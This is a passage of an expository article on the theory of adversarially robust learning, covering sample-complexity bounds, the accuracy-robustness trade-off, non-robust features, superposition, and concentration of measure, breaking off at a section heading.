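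Without an attacker, these problems become trivial. The classifier that answers 0 at 10, 20, 30 and 40 and 1 at 12, 22, 32 and 42 is right about every input that can occur, however the coins landed. A learner could return it without looking at any data, so all of the difficulty comes from the attack. This doesn't show that attackers make learning harder in general, because the same learner would do just as badly without an attacker if the inputs were 11, 21, 31 and 41 themselves, each labeled by a coin toss.

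### The robust shattering dimension

The robust theorem allows the correct answers to follow any pattern. A learner that only has to compete with a fixed class H of classifiers may have an easier task, depending on the *robust shattering dimension* of H, which Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) had already defined in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*. This dimension is the largest number k of pairs, each with a shared point, such that for each of the 2ᵏ coin outcomes, some classifier in H answers correctly throughout the perturbation sets of all k survivors.

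Rules of the form "positive if the number is at least t" have a robust shattering dimension of 1 against an attacker who can move an input by 1. For the pair (10, 12), the rule with t = 11.5 is negative from 9 to 11, and the rule with t = 10.5 is positive from 11 to 13. Two pairs are impossible because a set of classifiers that includes a robustly correct one for every outcome of the coins also labels the shared points in every possible way, and these rules can't do that for two points. The same argument shows that the robust shattering dimension of any class is at most its VC dimension d.

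Montasser and colleagues proved that a robust learner needs a number of examples at least proportional to k/ε. In this and the sample sizes below, ε is the amount by which the learner's robust error may exceed that of the best classifier in H, and no longer the radius of a ball. The learner may miss this target with probability at most δ.

So a finite robust shattering dimension is necessary for robust learning. As of 2024, when Gourdeau, Lechner and Urner wrote, nobody had shown whether it is also sufficient. They settled a related question about robust learners that run on a computer. Such a learner can exist only if a computer program can find, for any large enough collection of pairs, an outcome that H can't handle, but they showed that this condition is not sufficient.

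A finite VC dimension, however, is not necessary for robust learning. Montasser and colleagues give the example of an attacker who can replace any input with any other, while H contains every possible classifier. If there are infinitely many inputs, H has infinite VC dimension. But the attacker can make any classifier that gives different answers for different inputs fail on every example, so only "always 0" and "always 1" are worth considering. If either has no robust error, a single example identifies it. The no-free-lunch argument doesn't apply here because this attacker's perturbation sets all overlap and no two pairs can meet the second condition.

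### Why the learner may have to leave the class

In ordinary learning, a learner can pick the classifier in H that makes the fewest mistakes on the training data, and this works if d is finite and there are enough examples. The natural robust counterpart is the *robust empirical risk minimiser* (RERM), which picks the classifier in H with the fewest robust errors on the training set. Adversarial training approximates it.

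Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro showed that even when d = 1, RERM and every other *proper* learner (one that must return a member of H) can fail. The smallest case of their construction has three inputs, x₁, x₂ and x₃, whose perturbation sets don't overlap, and three classifiers in H. Each classifier labels every point positive except one hidden point, where it is wrong. That point is in U(x₁) for h₁, U(x₂) for h₂ and U(x₃) for h₃. All three classifiers label the unaltered inputs correctly.

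The distribution is uniform over two of the three inputs, both positive, and the learner gets one example. If the example is x₁, the learner can rule out h₁ but must choose between h₂ and h₃ without knowing whether the other input is x₂ or x₃. It guesses wrong half the time, and a wrong guess gives a robust error of 1/2, so the expected robust error is 1/4.

For a larger sample of size m, the construction uses 3m inputs, and each classifier has hidden flaws near m of them. No two classifiers share a flaw, which keeps the VC dimension at 1. Montasser and colleagues combined these constructions for all m into a single class of VC dimension 1 that no proper learner can learn robustly, however many examples it has.

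An *improper* learner, which may return a classifier outside H, can easily avoid this problem by taking a majority vote of h₁, h₂ and h₃. Each classifier is vulnerable in a different place, so at each hidden point two of the three are right, and an attacker can't fool the majority anywhere.

The 2019 paper generalized this by proving that every class of finite VC dimension is robustly learnable by an improper learner, for every perturbation set. The learner ran RERM on many small subsets of the data and combined the results by boosting, which trains classifiers one after another and gives more weight each time to the examples that earlier ones got wrong. Its sample size was roughly d·d*/ε, ignoring logarithmic factors. Here d* is the *dual VC dimension*, defined like d but with the roles of inputs and classifiers exchanged. It is about the same as d for some familiar classes, such as linear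 classifiers, but it can be as large as 2ᵈ⁺¹ − 1, which is 2,047 when d = 10. The sample size could therefore grow exponentially with d, and the paper left open whether this growth was necessary.

### The bounds of 2026

In August 2026, *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) reduced the dependence on d from exponential to linear. The learner uses *bagging*, a 1990s method that trains one classifier on each of many random resamples of the data and takes a majority vote. The only change is that RERM trains each classifier.

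Montasser explains why a majority vote can succeed where a single run of RERM fails. If RERM is run on many independent samples, each resulting classifier may err somewhere in U(x), so an attacker who sees that classifier can fool it. To fool the vote, the attacker needs one point that fools at least half of the classifiers, but for most inputs x, no point in U(x) fools more than a small share of them.

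Steve Hanneke and Amirreza Shaeiri reached the same rate independently, and published it in September in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*. If some classifier in H has no robust error, their learner needs a number of examples of the order of

$$\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\epsilon}$$

and if even the best classifier in H has some robust error, ε² replaces ε. (Montasser's bound for the second case has an extra logarithmic factor.) Both rates hold for every perturbation set, and both match the best possible rates for ordinary learning up to a constant. No learner could improve on them for all perturbation sets, because an attacker who can't change anything, with U(x) = {x}, is one of the cases they cover.

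Their algorithm is easiest to describe when some classifier in H has no robust error:

1. List every subset of the m training examples, including the empty one. There are 2ᵐ of them.
2. Run RERM on each subset to get a classifier in H.
3. At any input, return the answer that most of these classifiers give.

The central step of the proof is a leave-one-out test. For each training example i, the test builds the vote from the other m − 1 examples and checks whether an attacker could fool it on example i. Hanneke and Shaeiri prove that the vote fails on at most 60d of the m examples, whatever the perturbation set.

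Let q be the number of failures. For each failed example i, fix one point zᵢ in U(xᵢ) at which the vote without example i is wrong. The proof counts subsets in two ways.

Half of all subsets omit example i, and since the vote is wrong at zᵢ, at least half of those, or a quarter of all subsets, produce a classifier that is wrong there. This holds for each of the q points, so the average classifier is wrong on at least q/4 of them. If fewer than 1/16 of the subsets produced classifiers that were wrong on at least q/5 of the points, the average number of errors would be below q/16 + (15/16)(q/5) = q/4. So at least 2ᵐ/16 subsets produce a classifier that is wrong on at least q/5 of the points.

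The other count uses the VC dimension. A classifier's results on the q points form a pattern of rights and wrongs. With q points there are 2^q conceivable patterns, but a standard result, the Sauer–Shelah lemma, implies that a class of VC dimension d produces at most (eq/d)ᵈ of them when q ≥ d, where e is 2.718…. So some single pattern with at least q/5 wrongs must come from at least

$$\frac{2^m}{16\,(eq/d)^d}$$

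different subsets. Now suppose that the classifier trained on some subset is wrong at zᵢ. That subset can't contain example i, because RERM would then have picked a classifier that is right throughout U(xᵢ), including at zᵢ. All the subsets behind this pattern must therefore omit the same q/5 or more examples, and there are at most 2^(m − q/5) subsets that do. Comparing the two counts gives

$$2^{q/5} \le 16\left(\frac{eq}{d}\right)^{d}.$$

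The left side grows exponentially in q, while the right side grows only as a power of q. At d = 1 and q = 60, the left side is 4,096 and the right side is about 2,610, so the inequality fails. It fails by more for larger d and q, so q can't exceed 60d.

The m − 1 training examples and one new test input are m random draws from the same distribution, so any of them could equally well have been the test input. The expected robust error is therefore at most 60d/m. With d = 10, about 12,000 examples are enough to bring it down to 5%. A further round of voting, over classifiers trained on initial segments of the data, turns this average into a guarantee that holds with high probability. When no classifier in H is perfectly robust, the learner uses held-out examples to decide what share of the votes an answer needs, instead of requiring a simple majority.

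The calculation does not use the size of U(x), because the proof picks one bad point per failed example and then counts patterns only on those q points. This would not work for a single RERM classifier, since the bad points would change with the classifier.

### Limits of the guarantee

These results are consistent with the robust no-free-lunch theorem. A class that can handle every outcome of the coins for 2m pairs has a VC dimension of at least 2m, so the 2026 bounds require more than m examples. A class with a much smaller VC dimension is not subject to this requirement, but for most outcomes of the coins it contains no good robust classifier. The learner is only guaranteed a robust error within ε of the lowest in H, so if the lowest is 40%, the learner's may be 40% + ε. On some distributions, every classifier that is even slightly inaccurate has a high robust error.

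Computation is another limit. A vote over all subsets of just 100 examples would need about 10³⁰ runs of RERM. Both 2026 papers show that if the subsets are sampled at random, a number of runs proportional to d*, apart from logarithmic terms, is enough (Hanneke and Shaeiri need this many for each initial segment). The 2019 learner needed on the order of mᵈ runs, which is also 10³⁰ for d = 10 and 1,000 examples. But d* can be exponential in d, and Montasser proved that this many runs are sometimes necessary. For every d, there are classes with d* = 2ᵈ⁺¹ − 1 for which a learner that accesses the class only through RERM, and runs it fewer than d* times, can have a robust error above 1/5 with probability at least 1/3, however much data it has. In ordinary learning, three runs of the corresponding non-robust procedure are enough.

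In all of these counts, one run of RERM is a single step, although finding the classifier with the fewest robust errors may be very hard and can even be impossible. Gourdeau, Lechner and Urner constructed a class that a computer can learn in the ordinary sense, and perturbation sets for which a computer can always check whether a given point belongs to a given set. The class is also robustly learnable if one ignores computation. Yet no program can learn it robustly when the best classifier may have some robust error, because the learner would have to find out whether two infinite perturbation sets overlap. In their construction, this means deciding whether an arbitrary logical formula has a proof, which no program can do in general.

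This seems less worrying for images, which have finitely many pixels and brightness values. The practical difficulty with images is that adversarial training only approximates RERM, and the theorems don't cover approximations.

### When the altered input has its own correct answer

The 2026 bounds apply to original-label errors and have no counterpart for true-label errors. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) showed that robust learning is impossible for practically any class if the learner must predict the altered input's own true label and succeed on every distribution.

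In one example, one of two wall switches controls a lamp and the other does nothing. In all the data, both switches are up when the lamp is on and down when it is off. The learner must predict from the switch positions whether the lamp is on. Without an attacker this is trivial, because the learner can look at either switch.

An attacker may now flip one switch, leaving the left one down and the right one up. The lamp is then off if the left switch controls it and on if the right one does. The learner's classifier gives one answer for this position, so it is wrong under one of the two rules. No amount of data can help, since every training example agrees with both rules. Any classifier's true-label robust error, averaged over the two rules, is therefore at least 1/2. The original proof has the same structure but uses bit strings whose first two bits are always equal.

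The argument extends to almost any class of classifiers on strings of n bits, even if the attacker can flip only one bit. Such a class contains two classifiers that agree on one string and disagree on another. If the first string is changed into the second one bit at a time, the classifiers must go from agreeing to disagreeing at some step. Let z be the string just before that step, and let the distribution put nearly all its probability on or close to z. The training examples may then never reveal which classifier is correct, but the attacker can flip one bit of z to reach a string on which the two disagree. The only exceptions are classes with a single classifier and classes with two that disagree on every input.

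(The distribution in the published proof gives every string some probability, so the attacker doesn't have to leave the range of inputs that can occur. The price is a slightly weaker conclusion. A learner with an enormous sample could succeed, but the number of examples would have to grow faster than any power of n.)

Counting errors against the original labels lowers the standard that the learner has to meet, but it doesn't solve the lamp problem. Whichever rule is correct, the attacker can flip the switch that controls the lamp, and the classifier's answer then counts as right only if it stays the same. Both rules, including the correct one, have an original-label robust error of 1. If H contains only these two rules, the 2026 guarantee allows the learner an error of 1 + ε, which every classifier satisfies.

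Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, like Diochnos and colleagues, prefer true-label error for this sort of reason. They also conclude from their own theorem that requiring correct answers throughout a ball around every input may be too strict. Two ways of relaxing this requirement have had some success.

One is to restrict the distribution, for example to random strings of n bits. Diochnos and colleagues studied rules that answer "yes" only if certain bits are all 1. If the correct rule depends on 10 bits, about one example in 1,000 is a "yes", and the learner can soon work out which bits matter. If it depends on 40, only about one in a trillion is, so a learner with a million examples will almost certainly see only "no". A classifier that always answers "no" is then almost perfect without an attacker, but an attacker who can flip 20 or so bits can often change the correct answer to "yes", which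 the classifier gets wrong. Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues found that a learner can withstand up to about log n flips using a number of examples that grows only as a power of n. No learner can do this if the attacker can flip more bits.

The other way is to give the learner more information. In the lamp problem, flipping one switch and looking would be enough. A learner that can ask for the correct label of any string can exactly identify the rules just described, and is then safe from any attacker. But it must be able to ask about inputs as far away as the attacker can reach. According to *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023), if the learner can only ask about strings within a certain distance of its training examples, and the attacker can go even one bit further, learning these rules on every distribution is impossible again.

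The impossibility result depends on problems in which a permitted change to the input can alter its correct class. If the learner may assume that this never happens, the assumption rules out both rules for the lamp, and the two ways of counting errors give the same result.

### A problem in which robustness needs more data

In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018), Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues proved that, for a specific problem, robust learning needs far more examples than ordinary learning. This result seems to contradict the 2026 bounds.

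Each input is a list of p numbers and belongs to one of two equally common classes, +1 and −1. The classes are centred at θ and −θ, where θ is a fixed but unknown list whose entries have a typical size of 1. An input equals the centre of its class plus independent Gaussian noise in every entry, with a standard deviation σ of up to a constant times p^(1/4). The noise in a single entry can be much larger than the signal, but a classifier can combine evidence from all p entries. The attacker may change each entry by at most r.

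Without an attacker, one example is enough. The learner multiplies the example by its label, which gives a noisy copy w of θ, and classifies a new input x by the sign of w·x (the sum of the products of their entries). The error is at most 1%. Under attack, and for r between p^(−1/4)/4 and 1/4, Schmidt and colleagues showed that the number n of examples needed satisfies

$$c\,\frac{r^2\sqrt{p}}{\log p} \;\le\; n \;\le\; c'\,r^2\sqrt{p}$$

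for some constants c and c′. The upper bound comes from a simple learner that averages the noisy copies of θ from n examples. The lower bound holds for every learner, in the sense that with fewer examples and θ drawn at random, its expected robust error is at least (1 − 1/p)/2. That is hardly better than always giving the same answer.

A numerical example (not from the paper) shows why robust learning needs more examples. Let p = 10,000, let every entry of θ be 1 or −1, and let σ = 5 and r = 0.25. With one training example, w·x averages about 10,000 for an input of class +1 and varies by about 2,600 from one input to the next, so it is almost always positive. The attacker moves each entry of x by 0.25 in the direction that lowers w·x. This lowers it by 0.25 times the sum of the absolute values of the entries of w, or about 10,200. Most of that sum comes from noise in w, which still helps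 the attacker. The classifier is now wrong about half the time.

With four examples, averaging halves the noise in w, so the attack lowers w·x by only about 5,400. That leaves about 4,600, with a variation of about 1,350, so an attack succeeds on fewer than one input in a thousand. The classifier was already accurate on unperturbed inputs with one example, and the other three only reduce the noise that an attacker could exploit.

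The 2026 bounds concern the hardest distribution for a class. Linear classifiers of the kind used here have a VC dimension of p. Leaving out constants and δ, the two results compare as follows:

| Problem | Examples needed without an attacker | Examples needed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Schmidt and colleagues' Gaussian problem | 1 | between r²√p/log p and r²√p |
| Hardest problem that some linear classifier solves perfectly | p/ε | at most p/ε |

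For p = 10,000 and ε = 1%, the entries in the bottom row are a million, while four examples were enough for the Gaussian case above. An increase from one example to √p is large, but √p is still far below the worst case. The 2026 theorem limits only the worst case, so attacks can still make easy problems harder. In the pairs on the number line, for example, a learner needed data only when there was an attack. The worst-case rate is therefore not an estimate of how much extra data robustness will require on a particular problem.

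Schmidt and colleagues note that their lower bound uses only one perturbation per class, which the attacker applies to every input of that class. The extra samples are therefore needed even if the attacker doesn't study the classifier.

The number of extra examples needed for robustness depends on the distribution. Schmidt and colleagues also analysed a problem in which every entry of an input is either 1 or −1, and each entry matches the corresponding entry of its class centre slightly more often than not. One example is again enough without an attacker, and linear classifiers again need many more under attack. But a learner that first rounds every entry to 1 or −1 undoes any change smaller than 1, so it needs only one example even under attack. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that this is why robustness is comparatively easy on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits whose pixels are mostly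 black or white. Adversarially trained networks reached about 90% robust accuracy on MNIST.

The result was very different on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. An adversarially trained network fitted the training images almost perfectly even under attack and classified 87% of unaltered test images correctly, but its robust accuracy on test images was only 47%. Schmidt and colleagues suspected that the dataset was too small. The work on proper learners suggests another possible reason, that a single classifier with no robust errors on the training set can still misclassify points near new inputs. A vote among several classifiers might correct those errors, but should help much less if the shortage of data is the cause. Hanneke and Shaeiri list as an open question whether voting among adversarially trained networks would narrow the gap.

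## Tsipras and colleagues' constructed problem in which accuracy and robustness conflict

More data or a vote among networks might raise robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 above 47%, but neither would help much if no accurate classifier for those photographs is robust. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed a small problem in which accuracy and robustness provably conflict. The paper's original title was "There Is No Free Lunch In Adversarial Robustness (But There Are Unexpected Benefits)".

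### One strong feature and many faint ones

Each input is a list of numbers, called features, and belongs to class +1 or −1 with equal probability. Write y for the class.

- The strong feature is always +1 or −1. It equals y 70% of the time and −y otherwise.
- There are also n faint features. Each is y times a small number η (eta), plus independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1.

The attacker may change every feature by up to 2η.

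Let n = 1,000 and η = 3/√1000, or about 0.095. A single weakly correlated feature is nearly useless on its own, since its sign matches the class only 53.8% of the time. Dohmatob (2019) calculated in *Limitations of Adversarial Robustness* that such a feature shares at most η² nats of information with the class, which here is about 1.3% of the information needed to identify the class.

The average of all 1,000 faint features still has a mean of 0.095 in the direction of the correct class, but its standard deviation is only 1/√1000, or about 0.032. The mean is therefore three standard deviations from zero, so the sign of the average matches the correct class 99.87% of the time. For any number n of faint features, η = 3/√n gives the same accuracy.

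The attacker subtracts 2η, about 0.19, from every faint feature when the class is +1, and adds it when the class is −1. This moves each feature's mean from η to −η for class +1, and from −η to η for class −1, so the average of the faint features now gives the wrong class 99.87% of the time. Each change is less than a fifth of the noise in the feature. A change of this size can lower a strong feature of +1 only to 0.81, so its sign stays the same. With more faint features, the attack can be smaller. For a million of them, η need only be 0.003, and the attacker's changes only 0.006.

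### Where the factor 7/3 comes from

Tsipras and colleagues proved that combining the two kinds of feature can't help much. If a classifier has an ordinary accuracy of at least 1 − δ (δ here is an error rate, not a learner's failure probability), its robust accuracy is at most 7δ/3. At 99% ordinary accuracy, that is at most about 2.3%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has an ordinary accuracy and a robust accuracy of 70%.

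The proof relies on an attack that gives the faint features of one class exactly the distribution they normally have in the other. Let α be the classifier's error rate on unaltered inputs whose strong feature agrees with the class, and β its error rate on those whose strong feature disagrees. The classifier's ordinary error is 0.7α + 0.3β.

Now take an input of class +1 whose strong feature is also +1, and let the attacker shift the faint features. The result looks just like an unaltered input of class −1 with a misleading strong feature. If the classifier answers +1, it is right about the attacked input, but the same answer would be an error on the unaltered one. Averaged over the two classes, this happens with probability β. Such inputs make up 70% of the total. For the other 30%, whose strong feature was misleading to begin with, the classifier is right with probability α. Therefore

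$$\text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; 0.3\alpha + 0.7\beta \;\le\; \tfrac{7}{3}\,(0.7\alpha + 0.3\beta) \;\le\; \tfrac{7}{3}\,\delta.$$

A classifier can be right under attack only by giving answers that would be wrong without an attack. It gains the most robust accuracy for the ordinary accuracy it loses by doing this on inputs where the strong feature and the faint ones disagree. Following the strong feature on those inputs lowers ordinary accuracy by 0.3 and raises robust accuracy by 0.7, so the gain is 7/3 of the loss.

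A classifier can come close to this limit. With 1,000 faint features, suppose a classifier follows the strong feature one time in thirty, at random, and the average of the faint features otherwise. It is right 98.9% of the time without an attacker and 2.5% of the time with one, while the theorem's limit is 2.6%. No classifier gets above 70% under attack, because robust accuracy also can't exceed ordinary accuracy, and the limits 1 − δ and 7δ/3 are equal at δ = 0.3.

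In later versions of the paper, the strong feature can match the class with any probability s from 1/2 up to 1, and the factor becomes s/(1 − s). For s = 0.95 this is 19, so a classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy. If s were 1, there would be no conflict, because the strong feature alone would give a perfect classifier.

### No average, and no shortage of data

The proof doesn't depend on how the classifier was trained. The limit applies even to someone who knows the distribution exactly, so more data can't remove the conflict. In Schmidt and colleagues' Gaussian problem, by contrast, enough examples yield a classifier that is both accurate and robust. The 2026 bounds on robust learning don't remove the conflict either, since the lowest robust error any classifier can reach in Tsipras and colleagues' problem is 30%.

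The training method affects which classifier one gets. Tsipras and colleagues also analysed a standard type of linear classifier trained on unlimited data, for η of at least 4/√n and a strong feature that is right at most 97.5% of the time. With ordinary training, its accuracy is above 99% normally but below 1% under attack. Adversarial training sets the weight of every faint feature to zero, leaving only the strong one, because each unit of weight on a faint feature adds η on average to the evidence for the correct class but lets the attacker subtract 2η. When the strong feature is right 97.5% of the time, ordinary training is at most 2.5 percentage points more accurate than adversarial training and gives up nearly all robustness.

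This result is a "no free lunch" theorem in a different sense from Wolpert's, which averages over all labellings. Tsipras and colleagues chose one distribution and proved a limit that holds for every classifier on it. Their result doesn't depend on how datasets are weighted, but it also implies nothing about other distributions. It differs from the learning-theory form too, in which a perfect classifier exists but the learner lacks the data to find it. Dohmatob calls the result the "Basic No Free Lunch" theorem and extends it to wide families of distributions. Goodfellow and Papernot had worried in 2017 that no classifier may ever be both fully accurate and fully robust, and the theorem shows that this is true for at least one problem.

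The theorem counts errors by the original labels. This matters because the attack makes the faint features look exactly like those of the other class, so even a perfectly informed observer would usually choose that class. As with the parcel and the scales, that choice is wrong if the attacker has only tampered with measurements, and right if the features themselves determine the class.

### The accuracy cost on images

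Tsipras and colleagues built the problem to explain why adversarial training had lowered neural networks' accuracy on unaltered inputs, which they and others had observed. Their ordinarily trained network classified 92.2% of unaltered CIFAR-10 test photographs correctly. Adversarially trained networks classified fewer correctly, and the drop was greater when the attacker could make larger changes. The changes below are measured on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255.

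| Largest change | Ordinary network, under attack | Adversarially trained network, no attack | Adversarially trained network, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0% | 89.6% | 69.9% |
| 4 | 0.1% | 86.5% | 57.8% |
| 8 | 0.0% | 79.6% | 41.9% |

In the last row, training on an equal mix of altered and unaltered photographs recovered about 5 points of ordinary accuracy but lost about 4 points under attack. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, adversarial training lowered ordinary accuracy by at most 2 points. It improved ordinary accuracy when the training set of digits was very small, but this benefit disappeared as the set grew. The "unexpected benefits" in the original title were that the pixels with the most influence on an adversarially trained network traced the visible outlines of objects, while those with the most influence on an ordinary network looked like noise.

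*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust image classifiers with ordinary ones. The most robust CIFAR-10 classifier of these correctly classifies about 93.6% of unaltered photographs and 75.3% of those attacked with changes of up to 8. Both figures are far above those in the last row of the table, so the photographs themselves did not cause most of the apparent trade-off in 2018.

Some cost remains, however. Bunzel matched 184 of the robust classifiers with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design:

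| Test | Robust classifiers in the collection | Average loss of ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, each value changes by at most 8 | 98 | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-10, limit on the overall size of the change | 20 | 3.5 points |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes), at most 8 | 38 | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes), at most 4 | 30 | 8.5 points |

Bunzel had to use a related design for about half of the matches. The average losses are between 4 and 14 points when only exact matches are counted. Only two robust classifiers beat their ordinary counterparts, each by about 0.4 points. The losses have shrunk over the years but remain in the newest models in the collection, from 2024.

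Work from the second half of 2026 supports this. *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (2026) presents a method for networks that work out where a photograph was taken by finding a matching one. It reports that the method raised the score under attack from zero to 47.3% on one network and 55.3% on another, while lowering ordinary performance by less than 5 points on each. Plain adversarial training scored higher under attack but lowered ordinary performance by 13 or 14 points. A gain in ordinary accuracy also doesn't always bring an equal loss of robustness. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) reports that giving unaltered CIFAR-10 images more weight in training raised ordinary accuracy slightly on two networks, while accuracy against changes of up to 8 rose by 1.4 points on the smaller network and fell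 by 1.6 on the larger.

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimated how much further scale could improve robustness. They trained networks of many sizes on up to 100 million artificial CIFAR-10 images and fitted curves to the results. A larger run reached 74% robust accuracy. The curves level off near 90%, and reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. People also scored about 90% on the attacked images, and Bartoldson and colleagues attributed the errors to images that no longer fitted their original labels.

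All these figures describe classifiers that people have managed to train, so they can't establish whether a better one exists. That depends partly on how well separated the image classes are. There is some evidence that the constructed problem doesn't fully explain the trade-off on images. Extra data don't help in the constructed problem, but *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that additional unlabelled images have improved the trade-off. At least part of the trade-off on images therefore seems to come from a shortage of data.

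### Do real images contain faint features?

A year after the constructed problem, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that photographs contain features similar to the problem's faint ones. They define a feature as any function f that assigns a number to an input, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With classes y = ±1, a feature is *useful* if y·f(x) is positive on average. It is *robustly useful* if the average is still positive after an attacker has made y·f as small as possible for each input. A useful *non-robust* feature is useful but not robustly useful. Ordinary training rewards a feature only for being useful, so nothing in it favors ears and tails over a pattern that no person can see.

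Their best-known experiment goes as follows:

1. Take a training photograph, for example of a dog, and choose another class, such as "cat".
2. Perturb the photograph slightly until an ordinary network classifies it as a cat. To a person it still shows a dog.
3. Label it "cat", and do the same for the rest of the training set.
4. Train a new network on these pictures in the ordinary way and test it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

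The new training set looks mislabelled to a person. Yet when Ilyas and colleagues chose the new labels at random, a network trained on the set correctly classified 63.3% of the CIFAR-10 test photographs, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. The perturbations must have contained information that also helps classify unaltered photographs.

A perturbation might also slightly strengthen visible cat-like features, and a follow-up analysis by Gabriel Goh found that a small amount of the accuracy could come from this. A second version of the experiment largely avoids the problem by giving all pictures of one class the same new label, so that every dog, for example, becomes a "cat". Any visible features the network learned would then lead it to call real dogs cats, but it still scored 43.7%.

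In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training pictures to contain, as far as possible, only the features that an adversarially trained network uses. Ordinary training on these pictures produced a fairly robust classifier, which suggests that much of the vulnerability comes from the data and not from the training method. This would also explain why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another, since both have learned the same faint patterns.

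The account doesn't cover every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues cite Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed some that fool one network but from which a new network learns nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such examples "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots of a particular trained network.

Faint features do not always force a choice between accuracy and robustness. Ilyas and colleagues describe a problem with faint features in which a classifier can be both perfectly accurate and robust. Ordinary training misses this classifier, but adversarial training finds it. Tsipras and colleagues' 2018 problem has a conflict because its strong feature is wrong 30% of the time. So the relabelling experiments are good evidence that networks use faint features, but they don't show how much accuracy a network would have to lose without them.

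### Superposition as another explanation

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, look for the cause of adversarial examples in how a network represents features (things it detects, each with its own direction). A layer with 20 units can have at most 20 mutually perpendicular directions. If it has to represent 100 features, some directions must overlap, and activating one feature slightly activates others. This is called *superposition*. It does little harm on normal inputs, where few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many together. If 50 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.1, raising each of them by 0.1 raises the target's activation by 50 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.5.

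Gorton and Lewis trained 30 small networks to compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. When features were active less often, the networks packed in more of them and became more vulnerable, except for one dip where features had settled into pairs pointing in opposite directions. Adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension. In one comparison, the ordinary network had about twice as much overlap between features as the robust one.

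The evidence from a real image classifier, ResNet18, is less direct, because nobody can yet measure or adjust its superposition. Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks trained to split a layer's activity into separate features. The autoencoders worked better on more robust versions of ResNet18, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. A strong attack also raised the number of active features in the last stage from about 126 to 351. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that adversarial examples may have other causes.

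*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, a 2025 follow-up by Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, includes a cleaner test. Each input holds several pieces of evidence for each class, and the correct class is the one with the largest total, so one can recompute it after an attack. When the hidden layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded, because any change that altered the network's answer also altered the correct one. When the layer had fewer dimensions, attacks succeeded and closely followed the direction they had calculated from the overlaps. Attacks carried over to other networks 98% of the time if the data forced the networks into the same arrangement of features, and 5% of the time if the features were independent.

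The support is weaker on image classifiers. Stevinson and colleagues squeezed the ten CIFAR-10 classes through a two-dimensional layer, and the overlaps predicted how an attack affected the classes it wasn't aimed at, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions the correlation fell to 0.16, but some attacks still succeeded. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary.

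A classifier can also be vulnerable without compressing features. In the 2018 problem, the classifier that averages the faint features has no hidden layer and nothing to compress, yet the attacker still defeats it. Both explanations can still be true of the same network. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the relabelling experiment works because the perturbations activate overlapping combinations of features that are also useful on normal photographs.

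The two explanations differ more on what a network must give up to be robust. Gorton and Lewis think that if superposition is the main cause of adversarial vulnerability, the trade-off is unavoidable, because a robust network would lose the extra features that superposition lets it store. That seems right for a network of a given size, but a larger one could store the same features with less overlap. In the constructed problem, the 7δ/3 limit on robust accuracy would still apply to a larger network.

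## Dohmatob's theorem: when every imperfect classifier can be fooled

Dohmatob proved a limit that holds for a large family of distributions, whereas Tsipras and colleagues' limit holds for a single constructed one. If the inputs in a class vary in a suitably regular way, an attacker who can change them by at least a few times the natural variation within the class can fool any classifier that makes some errors on that class. The proof relies on a fact about high-dimensional spaces.

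### Concentration of measure

A point drawn from a standard Gaussian distribution in p dimensions consists of p independent numbers, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Its distance from the centre is nearly always close to √p. For p = 10,000, √p is 100, and two such points are typically about 141 apart.

Take any set of points with a total probability of 1%, and enlarge it by adding every point within a distance ε of it. How fast the set grows depends on its shape. A half-space, which consists of all points on one side of a flat boundary, grows the slowest. This is the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem from the 1970s. (*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) compares it with the oldest such result, which is about areas in the plane, where a disc grows the slowest.) The boundary of a 1% half-space is 2.33 from the centre.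 Enlarging the half-space by 2.33 moves the boundary to the centre, so the set covers half of the distribution. Enlarging it by 4.65 instead makes it cover 99%.

Every other set with 1% probability grows at least as fast, so at least 99% of all points lie within 4.65 of any such set. This is an example of *concentration of measure*, the tendency in many high-dimensional distributions for almost every point to lie close to any set whose probability isn't very small. The distance 4.65 is the same in every dimension, and it counts as close when p is large because typical points are then much farther apart.

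To apply this to a classifier h, let B be the set of inputs that h assigns to any class other than k. An input of class k lies in B if h gets it wrong, and within ε of B if an attacker can make h get it wrong. The original-label robust error on class k is therefore the probability that an input of class k lies in the enlarged set. If the class is a standard Gaussian and h misclassifies 1% of it, an attacker who can move inputs by a distance of 4.65 succeeds at least 99% of the time, regardless of where the errors are or how h was trained.

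### The condition on each class

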